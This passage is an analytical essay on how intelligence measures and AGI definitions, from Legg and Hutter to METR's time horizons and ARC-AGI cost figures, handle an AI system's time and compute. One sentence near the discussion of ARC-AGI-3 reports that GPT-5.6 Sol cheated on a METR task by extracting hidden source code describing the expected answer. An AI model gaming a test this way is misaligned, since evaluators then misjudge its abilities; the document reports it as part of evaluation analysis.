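Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a practical test for every kind of examinee, including humans, animals, machines and extraterrestrials, from "very slow to very fast systems". Their *anytime test* adjusts the complexity of its environments to the examinee's level. The examiner can stop it at any time and have an approximate score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The environments have to react immediately, so any delay comes from the examinee. The paper defines four tests, which differ in whether time is part of the measurement and whether the examiner can stop early.

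Suppose an examiner allows one hour. Someone who needs ten seconds per turn completes 360 turns, a system a hundred times slower completes three, and the thousand-year system completes none. Slowness reduces both the reward a system can collect and the examiner's evidence about it. If she adds up the rewards, the system with three turns scores badly however well it played. If she averages them, it may score very well, but she can't put much trust in an average of three turns. The thousand-year system gets a total of zero, and its average is undefined.

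Even if the score leaves out time, the result still depends on how long the examiner is willing to wait, as it does with the AGI score.

### Dividing by resources

Ben Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) includes efficiency in its definition of intelligence. It defines *pragmatic general intelligence* as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, weighted by how likely each goal and environment is. *Efficient pragmatic general intelligence* is that ability relative to the computational resources the agent uses. This second measure is close to what Legg and Hutter called a goal for engineers.

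A plain ratio of performance to resources can rank a trivial program far above a capable one. Imagine a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. A program that always answers C gets 25% right and needs perhaps one operation per question, while a capable system gets 95% right and needs a trillion. Dividing accuracy by operations gives 0.25 and 0.00000000000095, so the first program rates as more than 200 billion times as intelligent. The ratio handles extreme slowness well, since it falls to zero as the resources grow, but it can also grow without limit as the resources shrink.

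The designer's choice of which resource to divide by also matters a great deal. The emulation that an engineer pauses for most of every second performs exactly as many operations per thought as an unpaused one. If the denominator counts operations, the pauses don't lower its score, no matter how long they last. The denominator has to include time if the measure is to penalize latency.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also uses a ratio, and it also speaks of efficiency, but the denominator contains information. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

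value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

*Priors* are how much of the solution the system already contains before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training, and *generalization difficulty* is how far the final test differs from what the system could have learned by just fitting its training examples. Chollet defines all three using the lengths of shortest programs, then averages over possible courses of training and over tasks.

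Chollet sums up intelligence as the "rate" at which a learner turns experience and priors into skills, but this rate is per unit of information, not per hour. Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.5. If one needs 0.2 units of experience and the other 0.4, their ratios of difficulty to priors plus experience are 1.67 and 1. The ratios would be the same if the first system took a thousand years to learn and the second took a minute. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) goes further and interprets Chollet's definition as assuming unlimited data, computing resources and time.

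Chollet lists time, computation, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add to his formula. By time efficiency he means how quickly a system produces a "skill program", the part that then does the task. A time cost defined this way wouldn't penalize a system that learns chess in a minute but then takes a thousand years per move. Including the computation efficiency of the skill program, which is also on his list, might penalize it.

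He also argues that comparing the efficiency of systems that reach very different levels of skill is meaningless, so a fair comparison should fix a skill level that all of them can reach and measure how much experience each needs to get there. This would exclude the program that always answers C before its efficiency ratio was calculated, because it never scores above 25%.

*A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on agency in living things and machines, adds time to Chollet's idea. Its first approximation multiplies the competence gained by a measure of how well the system keeps itself going, then divides by the sum of four costs, for data, energy, development and time. The score falls towards zero as the time cost grows, and the other three costs keep it from growing without limit as the time cost shrinks. Seconds, joules and training examples have no common unit, so somebody has to decide how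 many joules a second is worth, much as the designer of an uncapped penalty has to pick the constant *c*.

### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) argues that AI theory had pursued the wrong goal, *calculative rationality*. A calculatively rational program eventually makes the choice that would have been best when it started computing. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.

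In their model, the environment advances at every tick and the agent acts, even if its action is to do nothing because its program hasn't finished. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the machine as well as the program. A *computable* behaviour is one that some program would eventually produce, while a *feasible* behaviour is one that some program on the given machine produces at the right moments. Far fewer behaviours are feasible than computable. For example, a program that searches chess to the end would choose perfect moves, but it would lose on time before finishing its search.

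A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the machine can run would do better in the environments that matter:

*l*_opt = the program *l* that maximizes *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

where *M* is the machine, *E* is a set of environments with their probabilities, and *V* is the expected value of what happens. On a computer with eight megabytes of memory there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most can't play chess at all, but at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian drily add that they are "not yet ready to announce" which one.

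For simple tasks they can prove which program is best. Suppose a machine has three methods, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a fixed deadline, the best program just runs the best method that finishes in time, so if the deadline is at six seconds it should use the method with a quality of 0.5. On a machine twice as fast, the third method takes only 3.5 seconds, and a program that still used the second would no longer be optimal, though nothing about it had changed. (Their theory also covers tasks where an answer loses value gradually.)

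Under bounded optimality, the slowed emulation is optimal if no other program would do better on its computer. This standard judges a program by what its hardware allows, so it can distinguish a bad method from a bad machine, which timing a system on one problem can't do. But if the machine is too slow to do anything before any deadline, all programs achieve equally little, and an empty program is as optimal as the emulation. The machine's slowness does lower *V*, the value that program and machine achieve together.

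The same idea could account for time in universal intelligence without changing the formula. If every turn lasted one second, whether or not the agent had decided, a slow program would count as a different agent *π*, one that mostly does nothing. Its score would fall towards that of an agent that never acts, which is not quite zero because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. With this time limit, Legg and Hutter would be right that a separate clause about limited resources is unnecessary.

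Pei Wang, an AI researcher, takes almost the opposite view from Legg and Hutter. In his 1995 definition, which they quote, intelligence is the ability to adapt to one's environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, has all the resources it could need, so by Wang's definition it isn't intelligent at all. Legg and Hutter's point about unbelievably powerful machines applies most strongly to this definition, though Wang could answer that some problems would be too large even for those machines.

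Wang's definition doesn't directly penalize slowness. A slow system usually has too little time, but it can adapt by giving a rough answer when that is all it can manage. A system that continues a thousand-year search while its surroundings change has failed to adapt. Completing the search would do no harm if it took a minute and the system had only a minute.

### As time goes to infinity

The table shows what happens to a system that always gives the same correct answers but takes longer and longer over them.

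| Measure | Where time enters | Score as latency grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Nowhere, since the environment waits | Stays the same |
| Universal intelligence with one-second turns | Missed turns | Falls to that of an agent that never acts |
| *Kt*, applied to the answering system | Logarithm of running time | Penalty grows without limit, by 20 bits per factor of a million |
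| Timed test of fixed length | Number of turns completed | Total reward is zero and the average is undefined |
| Ability divided by operations | Nowhere, if the delay is idle waiting | Stays the same |
| Ability divided by time | Denominator | Falls to zero |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Nowhere | Stays the same |
| Value *V* of a program on a machine | Deadlines and time costs in the environment | Falls if the environment has deadlines or time costs, otherwise stays the same |

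Wang's definition isn't in the table because it yields no number.

Dividing by time gives the thousand-year system a score near zero, as critics of additive scores want. But it also gives a score near zero to the mathematician whose successors are willing to wait for a proof, which seems wrong. Russell and Subramanian's *V* handles both cases because any time penalty comes from the task. The tradeoff is that *V* doesn't give a single score that depends only on the system. A program's value also depends on the machine that runs it and the environments the designer chooses, so a designer who chooses tennis matches will rank systems differently from one who chooses open conjectures.

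## Definitions of AI capability that fix a time or a budget

Nobody can run Legg and Hutter's formula on a commercial language model, so people who forecast or track AI progress use working definitions instead. Some of these include a length of time, such as "one-hour AGI" or "a time horizon of two hours". The hours in both phrases are a person's working time, not the AI's. This distinction matters a great deal for a system like the slow expert from the earlier comparison, which gets everything right but needs a million times as long as a competent person. A question that takes the person one minute takes the slow expert 1.9 years.

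### One-second AGI and one-year AGI

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. A system counts as a *t-AGI* if it outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time *t* per task. A one-second AGI has to beat them at tasks people do at a glance, such as recognising an object or noticing that a sentence is ungrammatical. A one-hour AGI has to beat them at sitting exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects. A one-year AGI has to beat them at basically everything, because people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts.

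Ngo's definition sets a time limit for the experts but not for the AI. When a commenter objected that holding people to one second was cheating, Ngo replied that he meant to compare what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time.

A one-second AGI therefore doesn't have to answer in a second. The slow expert could take eleven and a half days to name the animal in a photograph and still qualify. A shorter *t* also makes the bar easier for the AI to meet, unlike a shorter time limit on an exam, because its human competitors have less time to think.

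Ngo extends the scale to groups. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. The slow expert would qualify if its work were better than theirs, even if it finished a million years later.

Ngo deliberately left out how much computation the AI may use. He suggested that one could ask what fraction of the world's computing power it needs, but expected this to matter little, because a system that can do a task will almost always need a negligible share. A limit on that fraction would exclude a brute-force search that occupied every data centre on Earth, but not the slow expert running on one old chip, which uses a negligible share however long it runs.

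Leaving time out was reasonable for the models of 2023. The same commenter guessed that if GPT-4 couldn't answer a question about string theory in five minutes, it probably couldn't in a thousand years either. If extra time doesn't improve a model's answers, a definition can safely set no time limit. That is less safe for models like GPT-6 Astra, whose scores rise when they reason for longer.

A stricter version would give the system the same time *t* as the experts. The slow expert does in a year what a person does in 32 seconds, so it would fail at every level of the scale. But the stricter version would also change the ratings of ordinary models. GPT-6 Astra needs about three seconds to begin an answer even at low effort, so it couldn't be a one-second AGI, however well it did against experts who had an hour.

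### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a similar measure. A system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators first find out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, they pay skilled professionals to do it as quickly as possible, then take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give.

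METR then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. With *t* for the human time, *h* for the horizon and *β* for the steepness of the curve,

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the system should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The time the AI spends working doesn't appear in the equation.

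METR says that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up, and the same variation affects any measurement of *r*. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer by METR's measure. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work.

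The slow expert would succeed at every task if METR waited for it to finish, which would take about 228 years for a two-hour task. Its success rate would never fall to 50%, so METR could report only that its horizon was longer than the longest task. In practice, METR limits the tokens and time for each run, and all the runs, about a thousand, should take roughly a day in total if nothing breaks. In a day, the slow expert does less than a tenth of a second of human work, so it would fail every task and its horizon would be close to zero.

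The slow expert's horizon is therefore either above the top of the scale or close to zero, depending on a limit that the definition doesn't include. This hardly matters for the agents METR tests, because METR checks afterwards whether each model had enough tokens.

In the table that METR (2026) published in January, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest horizon, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR has since added newer models, but it warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

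METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a system with a one-hour horizon isn't necessarily a one-hour AGI. The November update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

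The AI's own speed matters again when estimating how much work it saves. The slow expert could have the longest time horizon ever measured without speeding up anyone's research. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, cautions that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. It says that converting horizons into a research speedup would require measuring the time people spend writing prompts, checking the output and waiting for it.

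### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework rates systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the framework put the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and that no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Speed is not rated separately, but it can affect a system's level through the evaluator's choice of tests. A slow but expert system could reach the top level on untimed tests and fail timed ones.

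*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out the company's newer framework, which lists ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, an evaluator calculates the share of a sample of adults that the system outperforms. Speed is not among the ten, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten abilities.

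Burnell and colleagues think speed matters. A self-driving car has to recognise a hazard quickly as well as correctly, and a system that fixes a bug in a minute is far more useful to programmers than one that needs six hours. They accept that speed is partly cognitive, because it depends on the strategies a system uses to solve a problem. But they leave it off the list because it also depends on hardware and network connections, and they recommend measuring response speed separately, across all the faculties.

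An evaluator who followed this advice would give the slow expert high marks on most faculties and report its response time of 1.9 years alongside them. That is more informative than the AGI score's speed component, which is zero for anything slower than an average adult. Some marks would be lower, such as the one for attention, because attention includes noticing sudden changes that require a response and the slow expert would notice most of them years late.

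The argument from hardware is weaker than it looks, because the same paper recommends testing a system as a whole, with its built-in tools and modules, instead of trying to isolate the model. If a search tool is part of the system, it's hard to see why the chip isn't. A defender could reply that a search tool changes which answers the system gives, while a faster chip only changes when they arrive. But that reply already assumes that the timing of an answer isn't part of how intelligent it is. (One of the paper's authors is Shane Legg, who with Hutter had left resources out of universal intelligence almost twenty years earlier.)

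The earliest definition of AGI that Burnell and colleagues cite includes speed. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge wherever a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. The slow expert fails this definition regardless of accuracy, because Gubrud requires speed as well as the other qualities.

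### Replacing a worker

Other definitions depend on whether machines could replace paid workers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites one from surveys of AI experts, in which unaided machines accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition doesn't mention speed, but most jobs have deadlines, and a machine that took 1.9 years to answer a customer could not replace a shop assistant.

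Slowness usually raises the price as well. Suppose the slow expert runs on a computer that draws a tenth of a watt. Over 1.9 years it uses about 1.7 kilowatt-hours, which cost 25 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A person who earns $30 an hour costs 50 cents to answer the same question in one minute, so the slow expert is cheaper if we count only electricity. But each answer also uses the computer for 1.9 years. If the computer costs $10 and lasts five years, that adds $3.80, which brings the total to about $4.05, far more than the person costs.

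With a cheap enough computer, the slow expert could still compete for work that nobody needs soon. A million copies with staggered starting times would deliver one answer a minute after the first 1.9 years, which might suit an archive in no hurry to catalogue its old letters. But the slow expert would be too slow for hospital work, so it fails the survey's definition, which requires machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply.

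An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to invent a weight for speed. Employers already know how long they can wait and what a delay costs them, and the answer differs from job to job, as it does in Russell and Subramanian's measure *V*. The disadvantage is that whether a machine counts as an AGI depends on facts unrelated to the machine. If wages doubled, a system that had been slightly too expensive could become an AGI without changing at all. Test scores can't settle the question either, because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, an economic definition can't be applied without evidence that machines are actually replacing labour.

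### Stating the conditions first

Some definitions count the slow expert as an AGI and others don't, even though its accuracy and response time are the same in all these cases. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that such disagreements come largely from conditions that definitions leave unstated. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side is allowed. The paper tests the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim, while those based on psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns did not.

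Evaluators should list the time allowed among the conditions before they see any results. Otherwise the verdict can depend on how long each evaluator is willing to wait, as it does with the AGI score.

Conditions other than time also affect claims about real models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a specialised software harness, but 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness. The model also needed about half as many actions per level as people did, but the slow expert could do equally well on this measure because it counts moves rather than seconds. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, such as the model's extraction of hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task.

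A claim about the slow expert would have to state at least whose time the definition measures and what happens to an answer that comes late:

| Definition | Whose time it measures | Treatment of slowness | Verdict on the slow expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's t-AGI | The human experts' | Ignored | Qualifies |
| t-AGI with the same limit for the system | The experts' and the system's | Late answers fail | Fails at every level |
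| METR's time horizon | The human professionals' | Ignored until a run reaches its limit | Longer than any task tested if METR waits, otherwise about zero |
| Levels of AGI | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests | High on untimed tests, low on timed ones |
| Cognitive framework of Burnell and colleagues | The system's, separately from its faculties | Reported beside the profile | High marks on most faculties and a terrible response time |
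| Gubrud's 1997 definition | The system's, compared with a human brain | A separate requirement | Fails |
| Better and cheaper than workers at every task | The employer's or customer's deadline | Higher costs and missed deadlines | Fails |

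## How test results change with the time and compute allowed

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, try a preview of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI asked for tests at two levels of compute, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 puzzles:

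| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens in all | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

o3's scores of 75.7% with less compute and 87.5% with more are two points on the same curve of score against compute, and neither is more truly its score than the other. The high-compute run cost about $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each extra puzzle solved, while a person would solve one for about $5. ARC Prize's public leaderboard accepted only runs that cost less than $10,000, so the 75.7% took first place and the 87.5% didn't qualify. ARC Prize also began to require a measure of efficiency, such as cost, with every reported score.

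The token counts are more certain than the dollar figures, because ARC Prize had no official price for the preview. It borrowed the prices of other OpenAI models and has revised its figures twice. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives Chollet's early figures of about $30 and $3,000 per puzzle, while Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reports an estimate ten times the second figure. Tom's Guide also quotes the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who calculated that the model wrote about 43 million words per puzzle at high compute, nearly as many as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. OpenAI released a different version of o3 the following April, which scored only 41% at low compute and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder.

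A month before the o3 test, METR had shown that two such curves can cross, so the ranking can depend on the time limit. On RE-Bench, its test of AI research engineering, AI agents did better than human experts when both had two hours and worse when both had 32 hours.

A year after the o3 preview, the same level of performance on ARC-AGI-1 cost far less. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an ARC Prize announcement that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, making it about 390 times more efficient. That factor depends on the estimate used for o3's cost per puzzle. It would be about 260 with Chollet's $3,000 and about 2,600 with the $30,000 estimate.

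### Longer reasoning, more attempts and more agents

A developer can spend extra compute on an answer in several ways, and they affect latency differently.

With *longer reasoning*, the model writes more tokens in a single attempt, so the wait grows roughly in proportion.

With *repeated sampling*, the model makes several independent attempts and something then picks an answer. If each attempt has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

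1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 44. More attempts don't help if the chance per attempt is zero. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer. That is easy for a computer program that comes with tests, but for a question about medieval history the user may have ten different answers and no way to tell which is right.

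Repeated sampling needn't raise latency much if the attempts run in parallel. Ten one-hour attempts take ten hours in a row but one hour at once, for about the same total cost. In the o3 test, the average attempt was about 56,000 tokens long at both levels of compute, so the extra compute went into more attempts, not longer ones. The time per puzzle still rose tenfold, perhaps because 1,024 attempts had to queue for the available chips.

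*Parallel agents* can also divide a task instead of each attempting all of it. This shortens the wait if the parts are independent, as with the pile of easy Sudoku puzzles, although combining the work takes some extra time.

### Scores at larger token budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI systems. For each attempt *i*, they recorded its final score *s*ᵢ and the number of tokens *κ*ᵢ the model had used when it first reached that score. With *N* attempts, the average score at a budget of *t* tokens is

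*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*ᵢ, summed over the attempts with *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*.

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times. Three attempts succeed, after 50,000, 400,000 and six million tokens, and the fourth fails. The model's score is 25% with a budget of 100,000 tokens per attempt, 50% with a million and 75% with ten million.

The researchers gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They also calculated how each model would score if it split the full budget among ten shorter attempts and succeeded whenever at least one was right.

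| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Success with one long attempt | Success with ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
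| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the mathematics set had only twelve problems. Gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. Even on one benchmark, therefore, extra compute can raise performance a lot or very little, depending on the starting budget.

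The last column makes the models look better than they are on Humanity's Last Exam, since someone who needed the answer wouldn't know which of the ten to believe. McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit several answers within an attempt, and in half of the attempts they told the model how it had done. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, because models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

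On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The long attempt also takes more time, because it has to proceed step by step, while developers can run the ten short attempts side by side.

Budgets matter most for long tasks. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates a time horizon for cybersecurity, much as METR does for its own tasks but at an 80% success rate. For the leading models, it was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the measured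 trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds, however, that scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training reach higher scores at any budget. A developer who uses a tenth as much compute for training needs about 25 times as much when the model answers to make up for it. Roskam's formula, under which any mind could solve any problem given enough time, therefore doesn't describe these models well, and Wang and Hanson's version, which has a ceiling, is closer.

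A token budget isn't quite a time limit either. McFadyen and colleagues count both the tokens a model reads and those it writes, and a model can read many tokens at once. Two attempts with the same token count can therefore take very different amounts of time.

### Unsolved problems at $300 each

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof.

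Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the first results. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, which ended when the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same version of GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all its attempts, the model solved five problems, or 7%:

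| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Solved in the $300 run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

The benchmark run cost about $20,000. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, eleven times as much, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. The solution to problem 548 cost $63 more than the $300 limit. Raising the limit to $400 for every problem could have added $6,600 to the cost of the run, for perhaps a one-in-three chance of solving problem 548. The other 63 problems remained unsolved after 172 attempts.

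These attempts don't isolate the effect of the budget, because the set-up changed along with it. Luck also mattered. The same model's solutions to problem 74 differed in cost by a factor of almost six, so a single attempt is a rough guide to what the model can do.

The limit on working time probably made little difference. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions in the benchmark run took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247, or about $15 an hour. At that rate, the $300 budget would run out after about 20 hours, well before the 72-hour limit. A cheap but very slow system would reach the time limit first. The slow expert would do about a quarter of a second of human thinking in 72 hours, so it would score zero with most of its $300 left.

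Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI lists no costs or times for outside solutions, so these show that the problems are solvable but not what budget a model needs to solve them.

### Games that keep moving

On all these benchmarks, the problem stays the same while the model thinks. A model can spend 72 hours on an Erdős problem that has been open for decades, but it would have to respond to a car on a collision course before the impact.

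Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that continue whether or not the player has decided on a move. The player crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards food that soon disappears, or cooks with a partner who doesn't wait. Each game measures time in tokens and advances after a fixed number of them, from 32,000 at the most relaxed setting to 4,000 at the tightest. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the game makes a default one.

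One study compared a planning agent, which reasons for as long as it needs, with a reactive agent, which always answers before the next step of the game. As time pressure rose, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of a possible 1. It was often carrying out a sensible plan for a situation that no longer existed. The reactive agent's score hardly changed with time pressure, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, because the agent took the nearest food even when this would trap it. A third agent ran both methods at once and let the reactive part read the planning part's unfinished reasoning. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as time pressure rose.

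Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real clock and again found that the combined design did best. However, each step lasted six minutes, so a 100-step game of Snake would take ten hours, much longer than a normal game.

In these experiments the slow reasoners had never practised under time pressure. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, tested whether such practice helps. They trained copies of one small language model on two similar games. One copy learned in games that waited for it, and another in games that kept moving and gradually sped up. The second copy also saw each change on the screen while it was still reasoning. When the researchers cut the time between updates from 400 tokens to 50, the first copy lost at least 97% of its reward, while the second lost 18% on kinds of task it had practised and 31% on new ones.

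At every speed tested, the copy trained to reason under time pressure did at least as well as one trained to act without reasoning. Reasoning first is therefore not always a disadvantage in a fast game, provided that the model stops in time.

Both copies had their time measured in tokens, so a faster chip would not have changed their scores. Their scores differed because of how they used that time, which is much easier to call an ability than chip speed is. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive for a similar reason. Someone who thinks a slow mind can be intelligent could accept all of this and still deny that hardware speed counts. The slowed emulation might be excellent at judging how much thought a problem deserves and still lose every game because it runs too slowly.

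### Falling costs as a reason to record slow results

The main argument against heavily penalizing answers that are too slow or too expensive is that costs fall quickly, so an ability that is impractical today may soon be practical.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with the prices of language models between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of about five to ten per year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

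If costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, a cost gap of *G* closes after

ln *G* / ln *g* years.

For a thousandfold gap, this gives:

| Yearly fall in cost | What it describes | Years to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | The lowest-scoring models on a test of hard science questions | 13.0 |
| 3 times | Better algorithms alone | 6.3 |
| 5 times | Lower end of the main estimate | 4.3 |
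| 10 times | Upper end of the main estimate | 3.0 |
| 31 times | The highest-scoring models on the same science test | 2.0 |

On the main estimate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost $10 in three to a little over four years. This extrapolates from less than two years of data, and the estimates are uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and co-workers that algorithms alone improve efficiency 3.22 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. At the rates in that interval, the same fall in cost would take 3.6 to 16 years. The paper notes that other measures of efficiency progress are much higher, and cites falls of 9 to 900 times a year in the raw price of a fixed capability. Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower partly because they count the cost of a whole benchmark, and newer models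 often cost less per token but use more tokens.

They also found that the cost of running the *best* models rose by a factor of three to 18 per year. New abilities therefore tend to be expensive at first and become cheap later. An evaluator who ignores expensive results will learn of many abilities only once they are widely affordable.

This matters especially for safety. McFadyen and colleagues note that performance at high budgets indicates what well-funded attackers could do, while performance at low budgets indicates what is available to people with fewer resources. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a collaboration with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. A bank would want to know if a model could find a serious flaw in its software, even if the model needed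 a month to do it and did poorly on a timed test.

### Cheaper is not the same as faster

Falling cost doesn't necessarily mean falling latency. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider of each model because providers can charge less for slower responses. Their figures therefore show how quickly the lowest price falls, not response times. OpenAI's customers face the same trade-off when they choose between its slower half-price service and its faster double-price one.

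Some causes of falling prices also shorten the wait. A method that needs half as many sequential steps saves both money and time. But if a chip becomes cheaper without becoming faster, or a provider accepts a smaller profit, the customer pays less and waits just as long. Cheaper chips let the customer run more attempts at once, but that doesn't shorten a chain of dependent steps.

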